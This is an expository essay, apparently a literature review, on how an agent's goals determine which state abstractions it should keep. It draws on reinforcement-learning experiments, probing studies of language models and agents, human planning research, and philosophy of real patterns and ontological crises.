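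In the column world, a three-by-three grid, the agent earns a reward for entering the right column. Always moving right is enough, so a reward-maximizing abstraction can merge all nine squares, while a reward-predictive one has to keep the three columns separate. The next task rewards a different column and moves a barrier, so the agent has to know which column it is in to decide whether to go left or right. If it kept the columns separate, it only needs to learn the new rewards and the new moves between columns, but if it merged all nine squares, it cannot represent a good policy.

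To check that this held beyond one example, Lehnert and colleagues tested all 21,147 possible groupings of nine states. They scored each grouping on one task, kept the best 5%, and tried those on other tasks. In one set of 100 tasks, the rewards and transitions were random, but the same hidden grouping fitted every task. Groupings chosen for how well they predicted rewards led to more reward on the new tasks than groupings chosen for how much reward they had produced on the old one.

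The advantage also appeared in mazes where any merging caused some loss because the agent needed its exact position. It shrank when the groupings were limited to three groups, which was too few for either kind of grouping to allow the best behaviour.

In another experiment, an agent faced sequences of 20 tasks, each with nine states that could be grouped into three in one of two hidden ways. The agent kept a library of groupings and could add a new one when none of the old ones fitted. When it selected groupings by how well they predicted rewards, it found the two hidden ones and needed no others. When it selected them by how well they maximized reward, it needed at least four or five to earn the maximum reward, because a grouping that suited one task often failed on the next.

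In those experiments, the agent had full knowledge of each task. Lehnert and colleagues then had agents learn five mazes by trial and error. Each maze had 100 squares and an irrelevant variable, either a light that switched on and off throughout the maze or a colour that changed in its right half. Both versions had 200 states, identified to the agent only by number. Two maze layouts were mirror images, so the best route in one was useless in the other.

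The reward-predictive agent had no advantage in the first two mazes, where it was still learning which states were equivalent. From the third maze on, it identified within a few episodes which of its two groupings applied, and it learned faster. The reward-maximizing agent merged states with similar Q* values (a version of Q*-irrelevance). It reused a grouping only in the third maze, which was identical to the first.

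In a final example, agents learned to play scales on a simulated guitar. The same note can be played at several places on the fretboard, and a reward-predictive abstraction groups these places together. After learning one scale, an agent using this abstraction needed about ten attempts to learn another that started on a different note. An agent that reused its successor features took longer, because those features depend on its old policy, and the new scale required a different one.

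Reward-predictive abstractions transfer because they preserve which states behave alike, and states can still behave alike after their transitions or rewards change. The abstractions stop transferring when the new goal depends on a distinction that the old grouping removed. For example, the grouping from the mazes with the light does not fit the mazes with the colours. Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also built a shared grouping into the tasks in all but one of their experiments, and they used only small environments whose states the agent could list.

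The results favour bisimulation over the looser criteria for an agent whose rewards will change, even though those criteria save more memory on a single task. However, a bisimulation abstraction also depends on the goal. In the grid with the lamp, the three columns would still work for a new goal of moving left out of the right column, but an agent that switched to goal B would have to return to the original states.

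A model can also be too closely tied to one policy. MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves, mostly along lines of play that it has tried. In 2023, Jinke He, Thomas Moerland and Frans Oliehoek found that its model could not reliably evaluate other policies, which limits how far MuZero can improve its behaviour by planning. Planning still helps because the search favours moves to which the current policy gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those moves.

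We would expect this from the theory of value equivalence, since MuZero's training tests its model on few policies. He et al. kept the reward the same. A new reward would be a harder test, because MuZero's model is not trained to keep information that affects neither the old rewards nor the old values.

### What a language model keeps while it plans

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Researchers often study what it represents with a probe, a small second network meant to recover some fact from the first network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains the fact. Li, Cao and Cheung argued in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (2024) that many probing studies had left out the important question of whether the model needed that fact for its task.

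REPLACE is a planning task designed so that the standard abstractions require different facts. The model reads a description of containers in a row, the objects in each, and how the objects should end up. It then writes a plan for an agent that can step left or right, pick up an object, or put one down. Useful actions earn a reward, and other actions incur a penalty, which is larger if the action breaks a rule.

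The full state includes the containers' names, which never affect anything. Bisimulation can drop the names but must keep every container's current and target contents. Q*-irrelevance needs only what determines the value of each action, such as the agent's location, the objects within reach and the containers it still has to visit. π*-irrelevance needs only which object to handle next and where it is.

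Li and colleagues probed models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 families. They tested some with two worked examples in the prompt and others after further training on the task (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning raised the share of problems that Llama 3 solved from 10% to 89%. The following table shows how well a probe could recover each fact from Llama 3 when it chooses the next action. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

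| Fact | Coarsest abstraction that needs it | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| names of the containers | none | 24 | 18 |
| contents of every container now | bisimulation | 8 | 8 |
| contents of every container in the target | bisimulation | 11 | 10 |
| agent's location | Q*-irrelevance | 20 | 99 |
| objects the agent is holding | Q*-irrelevance | 30 | 30 |
| objects within reach | Q*-irrelevance | 44 | 94 |
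| containers to visit, in order | Q*-irrelevance | 3 | 58 |
| next object to handle | π*-irrelevance | 36 | 84 |
| where that object is | π*-irrelevance | 18 | 92 |

After fine-tuning, the average score across all the facts each abstraction requires was 88 for π*-irrelevance, 73 for Q*-irrelevance, 31 for bisimulation and 29 for the full state. The bisimulation average includes the agent's location, which Q*-irrelevance also requires, and would be lower without it. As the model learned the task, it came to represent the facts needed to choose actions but not those needed to predict the whole arrangement of objects.

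The pattern has exceptions. The objects the agent holds affect the value of its actions, yet fine-tuning did not make them easier to recover. Before fine-tuning, the largest Phi-3 model retained the useless container names with a score of 40.

Li and colleagues also tested a second version of the task. Colour is irrelevant in the original, but in the new version the agent can paint objects and has to give them the right colours. The researchers fine-tuned one Llama 2 model on each version and tried to recover from each model whether a nearby object still lacked a given colour. The score was 0 for the model trained on the original task and 38 for the other. Even the second model kept almost no information about what colour each object actually was.

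This is good evidence that the task affects what a model keeps, although the painting action changed the environment along with the goal. Random exploration did not produce a more general representation. When the training examples included pointless but legal moves, the probes recovered less at every level.

The information missing at the moment of choice was still present elsewhere in the network. At the words that named the objects and containers, the probes recovered the container names perfectly from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model's activity, and the contents of the containers with a score of about 95. The model had a detailed record of the text and a much smaller summary for choosing its next action. If the goal changed, it could in principle make a different summary from that record, which an encoder that had discarded the information could not do.

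The experiments used small models and an artificial task, so current models may keep more. Li and colleagues also note that a successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe finds.

### The Othello board

The best-known evidence that language models build models of the world comes from the board game Othello. *Large language models learn to represent the world* describes how researchers trained a network on written sequences of moves and found that probes could recover the board from its activity. They altered the activity until the probes indicated a slightly different board. The network then predicted legal moves for the altered board, so it was using the information.

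*From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that the board can be read from such a network with more than 99% accuracy, and concludes that language models learn far more about the world than predicting the next word requires. If so, this would support the view that agents with different goals get the same abstractions from the world.

Li and colleagues offer a less ambitious explanation. One can work out most of an Othello board from the list of all legal moves, so a network that must predict legal moves needs to represent nearly the whole board. Even π*-irrelevance would then merge very few boards. The network may have learned the coarsest abstraction that serves its goal, which in this game is almost the full state.

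The experiment with the altered board cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both imply that the network uses its representation of the board. A better test would check whether the network represents information that never helps to predict a legal move, just as the container names in REPLACE never help with planning. By that test, the REPLACE results favour Li and colleagues' explanation.

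*From Tokens to States* also cites the finding that Llama 2 represents places and dates in an orderly way, which Othello's rules cannot explain. But a model that learns to continue all kinds of text has, in effect, many tasks, and some of them depend on where places are or when events happened. Johnston and Fusi found that networks trained on many tasks that share a few variables recover those variables. The Llama 2 finding therefore supports agreement among agents with broad goals, but not among all agents regardless of their goals.

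Researchers have also recently disagreed about whether models use everything they represent. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which longer prompts led a model to reorganize its representations suddenly, and a 2026 study which argued that a model may be unable to use such representations in later predictions. If so, a probe can overstate what the model can use for a new goal.

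### Compact memories for language-model agents

Language models increasingly work as agents that take many actions in a row. Before each action, such an agent usually rereads the full record of what it has seen and done. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this record the agent needs.

The researchers replaced the agent's full record with a short state, which a program updates after each action using the old state, the action and the new observation. The agent no longer sees the earlier record. A language model proposed changes to existing programs, and the researchers tested each new program by letting the agent attempt the task with it. They accepted a program if the agent kept at least 90% of the success it had with the full record. Among accepted programs, the search favoured those with shorter states.

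This criterion allows the agent to act differently as long as it succeeds about as often. The state doesn't have to predict rewards or observations, and the abstraction only has to work for one agent, here a fixed model called GPT-5.6 Luna.

The search produced a separate program for each of ten kinds of task, six in a simulated household and four in a simulated science laboratory. On 254 new problems, the agent's success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with the short states than with the full record, a difference well within the margin of error. The short states cut the text the agent had to read by about 70% for three kinds of household task and by up to 57% in the laboratory.

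The programs kept different information for different tasks. For moving an object, the program recorded the agent's location, the object it held and the places it had searched. For cleaning an object, it also recorded which objects were clean. A program for studying lifespans tracked each organism's stage of development, while one for genetics tracked plants, devices and the connections between objects. Two of the ten programs had no useful summary and kept the last 40 steps instead.

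Chittepu and colleagues tested which information mattered by hiding one group of fields at a time from the agent. The program kept updating the full state in the background.

| Hidden information | Change in success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| progress through the task | −36.1 |
| recent observations | −29.3 |
| places already searched | −29.1 |
| objects and containers | −15.5 |
| last action and its result | −10.0 |
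| objects the agent is carrying | −8.5 |
| current location | −5.2 |
| the goal | +0.5 |

Hiding the goal made no difference because the agent's instructions already included it. Hiding the record of which objects were clean had the largest effect. Success on the cleaning task fell from 73% to 4%, because the agent found the right object and then kept cleaning it until time ran out. The program for moving objects keeps no such record, so an agent that used it for the cleaning task would probably have the same trouble. Chittepu and colleagues did not test one task's program on another task, which would show most directly how much changing the goal hurts performance.

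The study supports the reward view, with two reservations. First, the search rewarded short states and considered one kind of task at a time, so it favoured programs that left out information only other tasks might need. Second, the programs overlap. Three of the six household programs record which places the agent has searched, presumably because an agent has to find an object before doing anything else with it. Shared steps like this could lead agents with different goals to similar abstractions.

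A different model could also use the same states. When Qwen-3.5-397B received the household programs unchanged, its success rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than with the full record, again within the margin of error. At least for the same task, how well the abstraction worked did not depend much on which of these two agents used it. The result is weaker evidence about agents that learn alone, because Qwen did not develop these abstractions itself.

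### People planning a route

People also leave details out when they plan. Mark Ho, David Abel, Michael Littman and colleagues proposed in *Nature* in 2022 that people choose a simplified picture of a problem by weighing the value of the plan it leads to against the effort of keeping its details in mind. More detail may improve the plan but takes more effort, so the best picture is the one for which the plan's value exceeds the effort by the most.

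Suppose that a planner loses one point for each step of a route and one point for each obstacle it keeps in mind. A wall across the direct route is worth including if overlooking it would lead to a six-step detour. A wall in a far corner is not worth including, because it doesn't affect the route. If the goal moved to that corner, the corner wall might become worth including, and the other wall might no longer be.

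Ho and colleagues had people plan routes through on-screen mazes and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include when planning, and remembered those obstacles better. These results agree with the reward view, and in particular with the idea that a good abstraction depends on the agent's limits as well as its goal.

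Later work suggests that what people keep depends on how human attention works as well as on the goal. In 2025, Jason da Silva Castanheira, Nicholas Shea and Stephen Fleming found that people tend to attend to nearby obstacles together, whether or not all of them are relevant. People simplified a maze more easily when the relevant obstacles were on one side. An artificial agent need not share this constraint.

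These experiments show what people have in mind while they pursue one goal, but not that they lose the other details of the maze. The maze stays on the screen, so a person with a new goal can look again. Similarly, the language models in REPLACE kept the full description in one place and a summary for choosing actions in another. An agent that can return to a detailed record does not have to choose its abstraction in advance.

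There is less evidence about what remains after the goal changes. Lehnert and colleagues discuss experiments on rodents that had recently received one reward, such as food, and now wanted another, such as water. During rest, a rodent's brain replays patterns of activity from earlier experience. The replay favoured places connected with the old reward, even though the animals were already seeking the new one. Lehnert and colleagues speculate that replay may help to build an abstraction from the rewards an animal has received, which would explain why replay lags behind the animal's current goal.

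A proposed experiment would test whether people learn reward-predictive abstractions. Participants would solve a series of mazes in which the rewards and the effects of moves both change, while the same squares remain equivalent throughout. People who had learned a reward-predictive abstraction should improve from one maze to the next, while people who had learned only which places they tend to visit should have to start again each time. Earlier experiments on the successor representation in people had not changed both the rewards and the effects of moves, so they could not distinguish these possibilities.

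## Whether an abstraction that depends on interests is still a fact about the world

Agents with different goals may correctly keep different information about the same environment. This raises the question of whether a grouping of states is a fact about the environment or only a point of view. Philosophers have a similar disagreement about whether beliefs really exist or are only a convenient way to predict what people will do. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended a middle position by asking what makes any pattern real.

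### Patterns and noise

Dennett's main example is a set of six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. One program produced all six by printing five black bars and adding random noise, ranging from very little to enough to hide the bars completely. Listing every dot in a picture takes 900 bits. If only 1% of the dots differ from the bar pattern, describing the bars and then the exceptions is much shorter, since the exceptions take about 73 bits in an efficient code. At 25%, the exceptions take about 730 bits, and at 50%, describing the bars saves nothing. On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

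Observers who tolerate different amounts of error may use different patterns. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern with many exceptions and allows for them when choosing odds. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. Brown makes fewer mistakes but has to work harder for each prediction, so Jones may earn just as much by placing more bets. Both patterns are real, and both people can get rich by betting on them. By contrast, Dennett notes, nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns.

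According to Dennett, the best pattern for an observer depends on how quickly the observer can detect the pattern, how dangerous errors are, and how much calculation the observer can do. A bird that eats insects has to track them one at a time, while an anteater can treat all the ants in an area as a single mass.

Dennett gives no rule for getting from these considerations to a particular pattern, but state abstraction does. Once someone specifies the transition probabilities, the reward function and what the agent must preserve (its rewards, its values or only its choice of actions), the states it may merge are mathematically determined. Tolerance for error is a number, ε, and theorems limit how much reward the agent can lose by accepting errors up to that size.

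A distinction can matter to a goal even if it forms no pattern in Dennett's sense. Suppose an agent in the grid presses 900 times and records whether the lamp was on each time. The lamp is on at random half the time, so the record almost certainly has no description much shorter than 900 bits. Yet goal C, which rewards pressing only when the lamp is on, requires the agent to track the lamp. A pattern appears only when the record includes the rewards, because a single short rule gives every reward from the state of the lamp, while listing the rewards would take another 900 bits. Goal C therefore picks out the relation between lamp and reward rather than a regularity in the lamp itself.

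### Patterns without an observer

James Ladyman and Don Ross, in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, build on Dennett's idea but do not tie real patterns to any particular observer. They hold that to exist is to be a real pattern. A real pattern must support predictions beyond the data in which someone found it, and some physically possible device must be able to make those predictions with less computation than a full list of details would require. The device need not exist or have goals. The pattern must also be indispensable, so it does not count if a simpler one would support the same predictions. Ladyman and Ross accept that what exists depends on the scale of measurement, but they regard this dependence as a fact about the world.

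On this view, an agent's goal affects which real patterns the agent tracks, but not which patterns exist. In the grid, the agent's column changes in a regular way whether or not anyone wants to reach the right column. The earlier result about classes of goals fits this view, since the transition probabilities determine which partitions are consistent and the goals determine which of these to use.

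There may be too many patterns, because any set of data can be divided into pattern and noise in indefinitely many ways, depending on how much noise one accepts. Requiring patterns to be indispensable excludes some of these divisions. But an agent with limited memory still has to choose among the rest, and a theory that leaves out goals cannot determine which it should choose.

### Relative to a goal and still objective

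A fact can depend on a goal without depending on anyone's opinion. Whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on which species eats it, but a person who believes that a death cap is safe to eat is wrong. The coarsest bisimulation likewise depends on the reward function, but Dean and Givan proved that there is exactly one for any given transition probabilities and reward function. An agent with goal B would therefore be wrong to deny that the coarsest correct grouping for goal A is by column.

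An agent can be wrong about its own grouping. If an agent with goal A happened to collect its first few rewards in the middle row, it might start sorting states by row, and its predictions would then fail.

A person can also work out the right grouping of states for a goal they do not share. Anyone who has the transition probabilities and the reward function can run Dean and Givan's algorithm. Similarly, a pest controller can learn which differences between kitchens matter to a rat without sharing the rat's goals.

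Some criteria allow several equally good partitions. Suppose actions a and b are equally good in state x, only a is best in state y, and only b is best in state z. Under π*-irrelevance, x can share a group with y or with z, but not with both, so there are two equally coarse partitions. The safe with a five-bit password is another example, with 32 equally good partitions. In such cases, it is still a fact that certain partitions tie for best, but no fact determines which of them an agent should use.

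The grouping also depends on the exact reward function, which is more specific than what people usually mean by a goal. Two reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal but produce different bisimulations, as in reward shaping. Knowing only what an agent is trying to do may therefore not be enough to compute its groups.

### Merging forecasts

Causal states group histories that give the same probabilities for the future. Brodu (2011), in *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States*, merges causal states using a utility function U(y, z), the payoff for acting on prediction y when the outcome is z. Two histories belong to the same "decisional state" if they have the same best predictions and the same expected utility.

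In Brodu's example, someone has to decide whether to set up equipment outdoors. Setting it up earns 1 if the day is sunny and loses 2 if it rains. Leaving it inside loses 1 if the day is sunny, because the owner has missed an opportunity, and earns 0 if it rains. If the chance of rain is p, setting the equipment up is worth 1 − 3p and leaving it inside is worth p − 1, so the owner should set it up if the chance of rain is below 50%.

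Suppose there are four causal states with different chances of rain. The table below compares Brodu's payoffs with those of a second owner, for whom leaving the equipment inside is always worth 0.

| Chance of rain | Best choice, Brodu's payoffs | Expected utility | Best choice, second owner | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | outside | 0.7 | outside | 0.7 |
| 40% | outside | −0.2 | inside | 0 |
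| 80% | inside | −0.2 | inside | 0 |
| 90% | inside | −0.1 | inside | 0 |

With Brodu's payoffs, grouping the forecasts by best choice alone gives two groups, which Brodu calls iso-prediction states. But no two forecasts share both a best choice and an expected utility, so there are four decisional states. For the second owner, the last three forecasts share both, so there are only two decisional states. The owners need different groups, although neither influences the weather and both can accept the same four forecasts.

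Brodu separates the causal states, which describe the system independently of any user, from the user's utility function, which adds information that is not in the data. A utility function of this kind can merge causal states but can never require an agent to split them. Goal C is again an exception, because its reward depends on the present observation.

The method also assumes that decisions do not affect the system. This is reasonable for someone planning around the weather but not for a doctor deciding whether to give a patient a drug. And unlike with the groups in a bisimulation, the probability of the next decisional state may depend on earlier ones as well as on the present one. An agent that remembered only its present decisional state could therefore lose information it needs for its next decision.

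### Causes and effects grouped by utility

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, apply a similar idea to causes. They start from a method by Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues that does not depend on goals. That method merges two causes if they give every effect the same probability, and merges two effects if they are equally likely under every cause.

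Kinney and Watson use invented figures for smoking and age at death to show how Chalupka's method can go wrong. In their example, Marlboro smokers have a 2.6% chance of dying before 50, and smokers of other brands have a 2.4% chance. The method keeps the two kinds of smoker apart because of such tiny differences. But it merges dying before 50 with living past 90, because the two outcomes happen to be equally likely for each smoking habit.

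Kinney and Watson instead merge effects if the agent values them equally whatever the cause, which keeps an early death separate from a late one. They sort causes by whether each gives the agent the highest expected utility. In their example, not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, smoking Marlboro 1,772 and smoking another brand 1,729, so the two kinds of smoking merge because neither is the best option. This rule is very coarse, since it would also merge smoking with a poison that killed everyone before 50.

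Kinney and Watson consider the objection that their method discovers nothing and "regurgitates the interests of an arbitrary agent". They answer that scientific discovery is itself goal-directed. Their analysis of weather data suggests a stronger answer. They took 13,140 weeks of wind and sea temperature measurements from the Pacific and imagined an agent that wants the sea to be close to 26°C. Chalupka's method had found four wind patterns. Kinney and Watson's method picked out only one distinctive pattern, a strong westerly wind along the equator, which is a cause of the El Niño warming.

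The agent's utility function did not mention wind, so the method must have learned from the data which winds mattered. But the objection is correct about the groups of effects, which depend only on the utility function and would be the same whatever caused the sea to warm.

### Whether a goal needs states to begin with

A different objection is that the approach is circular. A reward function assigns numbers to states and actions, so someone has to divide the world into states before there can be a goal. If a designer described the grid as nine squares and left out the lamp, they couldn't even state goal C. The goal then seems to determine only which existing distinctions an agent may ignore.

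Bisimulation starts with fine-grained states, takes a reward function that assigns numbers to them, and then groups them. The theory therefore does not explain where the fine-grained states come from, but it is not circular, because neither the states nor the rewards depend on the groups. Anyone who wants to explain every division of the world by goals has to start from something other than states, because a set of states is already a division of the world.

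Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, start from the agent's observations and actions. An experience is a sequence of these, such as the turns a rat takes in a maze and what it smells after each. In a given environment, every policy makes some experiences more likely than others, and so produces a probability distribution over experiences. A goal is a ranking of these distributions. If A ≽ B means that the agent likes distribution A at least as much as B, then

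A and B belong to the same telic state if A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

"Telic" comes from the Greek word for an end or purpose. No reward function or prior set of states appears in the definition.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of six routes from a person's home to a park. If the person only wants to reach the park, all six are equally good and form a single telic state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass a favourite café form one telic state and the others form a second. The paper traces the idea of grouping things by goal to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group different objects under one concept because they serve the same purpose. Things count as cups, for example, because people can drink from them.

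Few distributions are exactly equal in value, so Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, add a tolerance ε. The agent treats two distributions as equal if their chances of producing the desired outcome differ by no more than ε. Like Dennett's observers, agents with the same goal but different tolerances may draw different distinctions. Someone still has to decide where one group ends and the next begins, because the tolerance alone does not produce groups. If ε is 0.1, a chance of 0.50 counts as equal to 0.58, and 0.58 counts as equal to 0.66, but 0.50 does not count as equal to 0.66.

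### A division moved into the observations

Telic states also depend on a prior division, as the 2023 paper's study of rats shows. Each rat smelled one of three odours and then poked its nose into a well on the left or right to get sugar water. Amir, Niv and Langdon first described the task with seven observations, such as "big amount" and "short delay", and three actions, then looked for the goal that best fitted each rat's behaviour. The real rats' goals gave more weight to larger amounts and shorter delays than those of simulated rats that chose at random. The real and simulated rats did not differ significantly in their preference for one side over the other.

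The study is a good example of outsiders working out a goal they do not share. But the researchers could only identify goals that concerned the observations and actions they had listed. If a rat had cared about the temperature of the water, they could not have discovered this.

Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "shifts the burden" from explaining states to explaining observations and actions. They suggest that goals may shape these too, and cite research on how motivation affects perception. But an account of how a goal shapes perception must start from a description of what the agent's senses receive, which is another division made before the goal has any effect.

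The move is still an improvement for animals, because a designer chooses the states in a model while an animal's senses limit what it can observe. Amir and colleagues say that an agent constructs its telic states instead of discovering them, but the agent can still be wrong about them. The walker's preferences put routes with coffee in a separate group, but the walker may be wrong about which routes belong to it, for example because a café has closed.

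### When the model changes

A learning agent may replace the model in which its designer stated its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning.

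Some changes to an agent's model are easy to handle. Suppose an agent with goal A models only the three columns and then discovers the rows and the lamp. It can treat each new state as it treated the column containing that state, because the columns are still a bisimulation in the larger model. Changes are harder to handle when the old states do not correspond to any grouping of the new ones.

De Blanc tested a way of translating an agent's goal when its model of the world changes. In the test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see when it is at either end, but the places in between look alike. It then learns there are five places. The method searches for two maps, one from the new states to the old and one back. Each map gives probabilities, so a new state may correspond partly to one old state and partly to another.

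Good maps allow each model to stand in for the other. The agent should be able to translate its state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back, with nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc's program adjusted both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it could. The value of a new state s is then

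U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U_old(t),

where the sum runs over the old states t, and φ(t | s) is the probability that the map assigns to t.

In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor corresponded to the same end of the old one. The second place corresponded to the old second place, the fourth to the old third, and the middle about equally to the old second and third. The right end kept its value of 1 and every other place had a value of 0, as hoped.

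This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the right end. If its goal had been to stand in the third of the four places, the same map would give the fourth place in the new corridor a value of 1 and the middle a value of about 0.5. That would suit a designer who meant "one step from the right end", but not one who meant "two steps from the left end". Both descriptions fit the same place in the old corridor, so the old goal does not determine which one the agent should follow.

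de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too long for large models. It also requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same. One could avoid translation altogether by defining the goal on observations, as reinforcement learning does when an agent maximizes a reward signal. De Blanc rejects this because designers usually care about the world and not about the signal, which an agent might learn to manipulate. The same objection applies to telic states. A goal that ranks only experiences cannot distinguish a walk to the park from a perfect simulation of one.

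### Whether two agents disagree

One agent can group the grid's 18 states by column because columns suit goal A, while another groups them by row because rows suit goal B. The two groupings are compatible, since both facts can hold under the same transition probabilities. They would conflict if the agents had the same goal and each grouping were claimed to be the coarsest correct one.

Neither agent can describe the other's groups in terms of its own. The column gives no information about the row, so the best the agents can do to translate "right column" into rows is to assign each row a probability of 1/3. They need a finer description, such as the nine squares, in which each column and each row is a set of three. An agent that has kept only the column has to start observing the row again before it can use this description.

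| Account | Do agents with different groups disagree? | How can one describe the other's groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | not necessarily, even if some of their predictions conflict | as a different division of the same data into pattern and noise |
| Ladyman and Ross | no, if both patterns are real | by learning the pattern, without reference to the other's goal |
| Bisimulation | no, if each grouping is correct for its own goal | as sets of finer states, computed from the other's reward function |
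| Brodu | no, if they accept the same causal states | as sets of causal states, computed from the other's utility function |
| Kinney and Watson | no, if they accept the same causal probabilities | as sets of finer causes and effects, computed from the other's utility function |
| Amir and colleagues | no, they rank experiences differently | as classes of experience distributions, if both have the same observations and actions |

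Dennett goes furthest in allowing that conflicting descriptions may both be acceptable. In his example, Brown and Jones each have an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. They sometimes make opposite predictions, such as whether she will order steak or lobster, and each treats their own wrong predictions as noise. Dennett holds that if both accounts do equally well over the long run, there may be no deeper fact about which one describes her real beliefs.

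Two exact bisimulations of the same environment cannot conflict in this way, because both give the true probabilities of whatever they describe. Approximate abstractions can give conflicting predictions, but the full transition probabilities determine which is closer to the truth. An MDP therefore always contains the deeper fact that Dennett thinks may be missing in Ella's case. People trying to understand one another have no such complete model to consult.

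The philosopher Andersen defends a form of realism in which different lists of what exists should be coherent and connected, but no single list has to be the correct one and none has to reduce to another. In the grid, the squares connect the columns with the rows. Agents with different sensors may lack a shared description of this kind. An agent that could not see the lamp might notice that another agent presses only sometimes, but it could describe that agent's groups only as the states in which the other agent presses and the states in which it does not.
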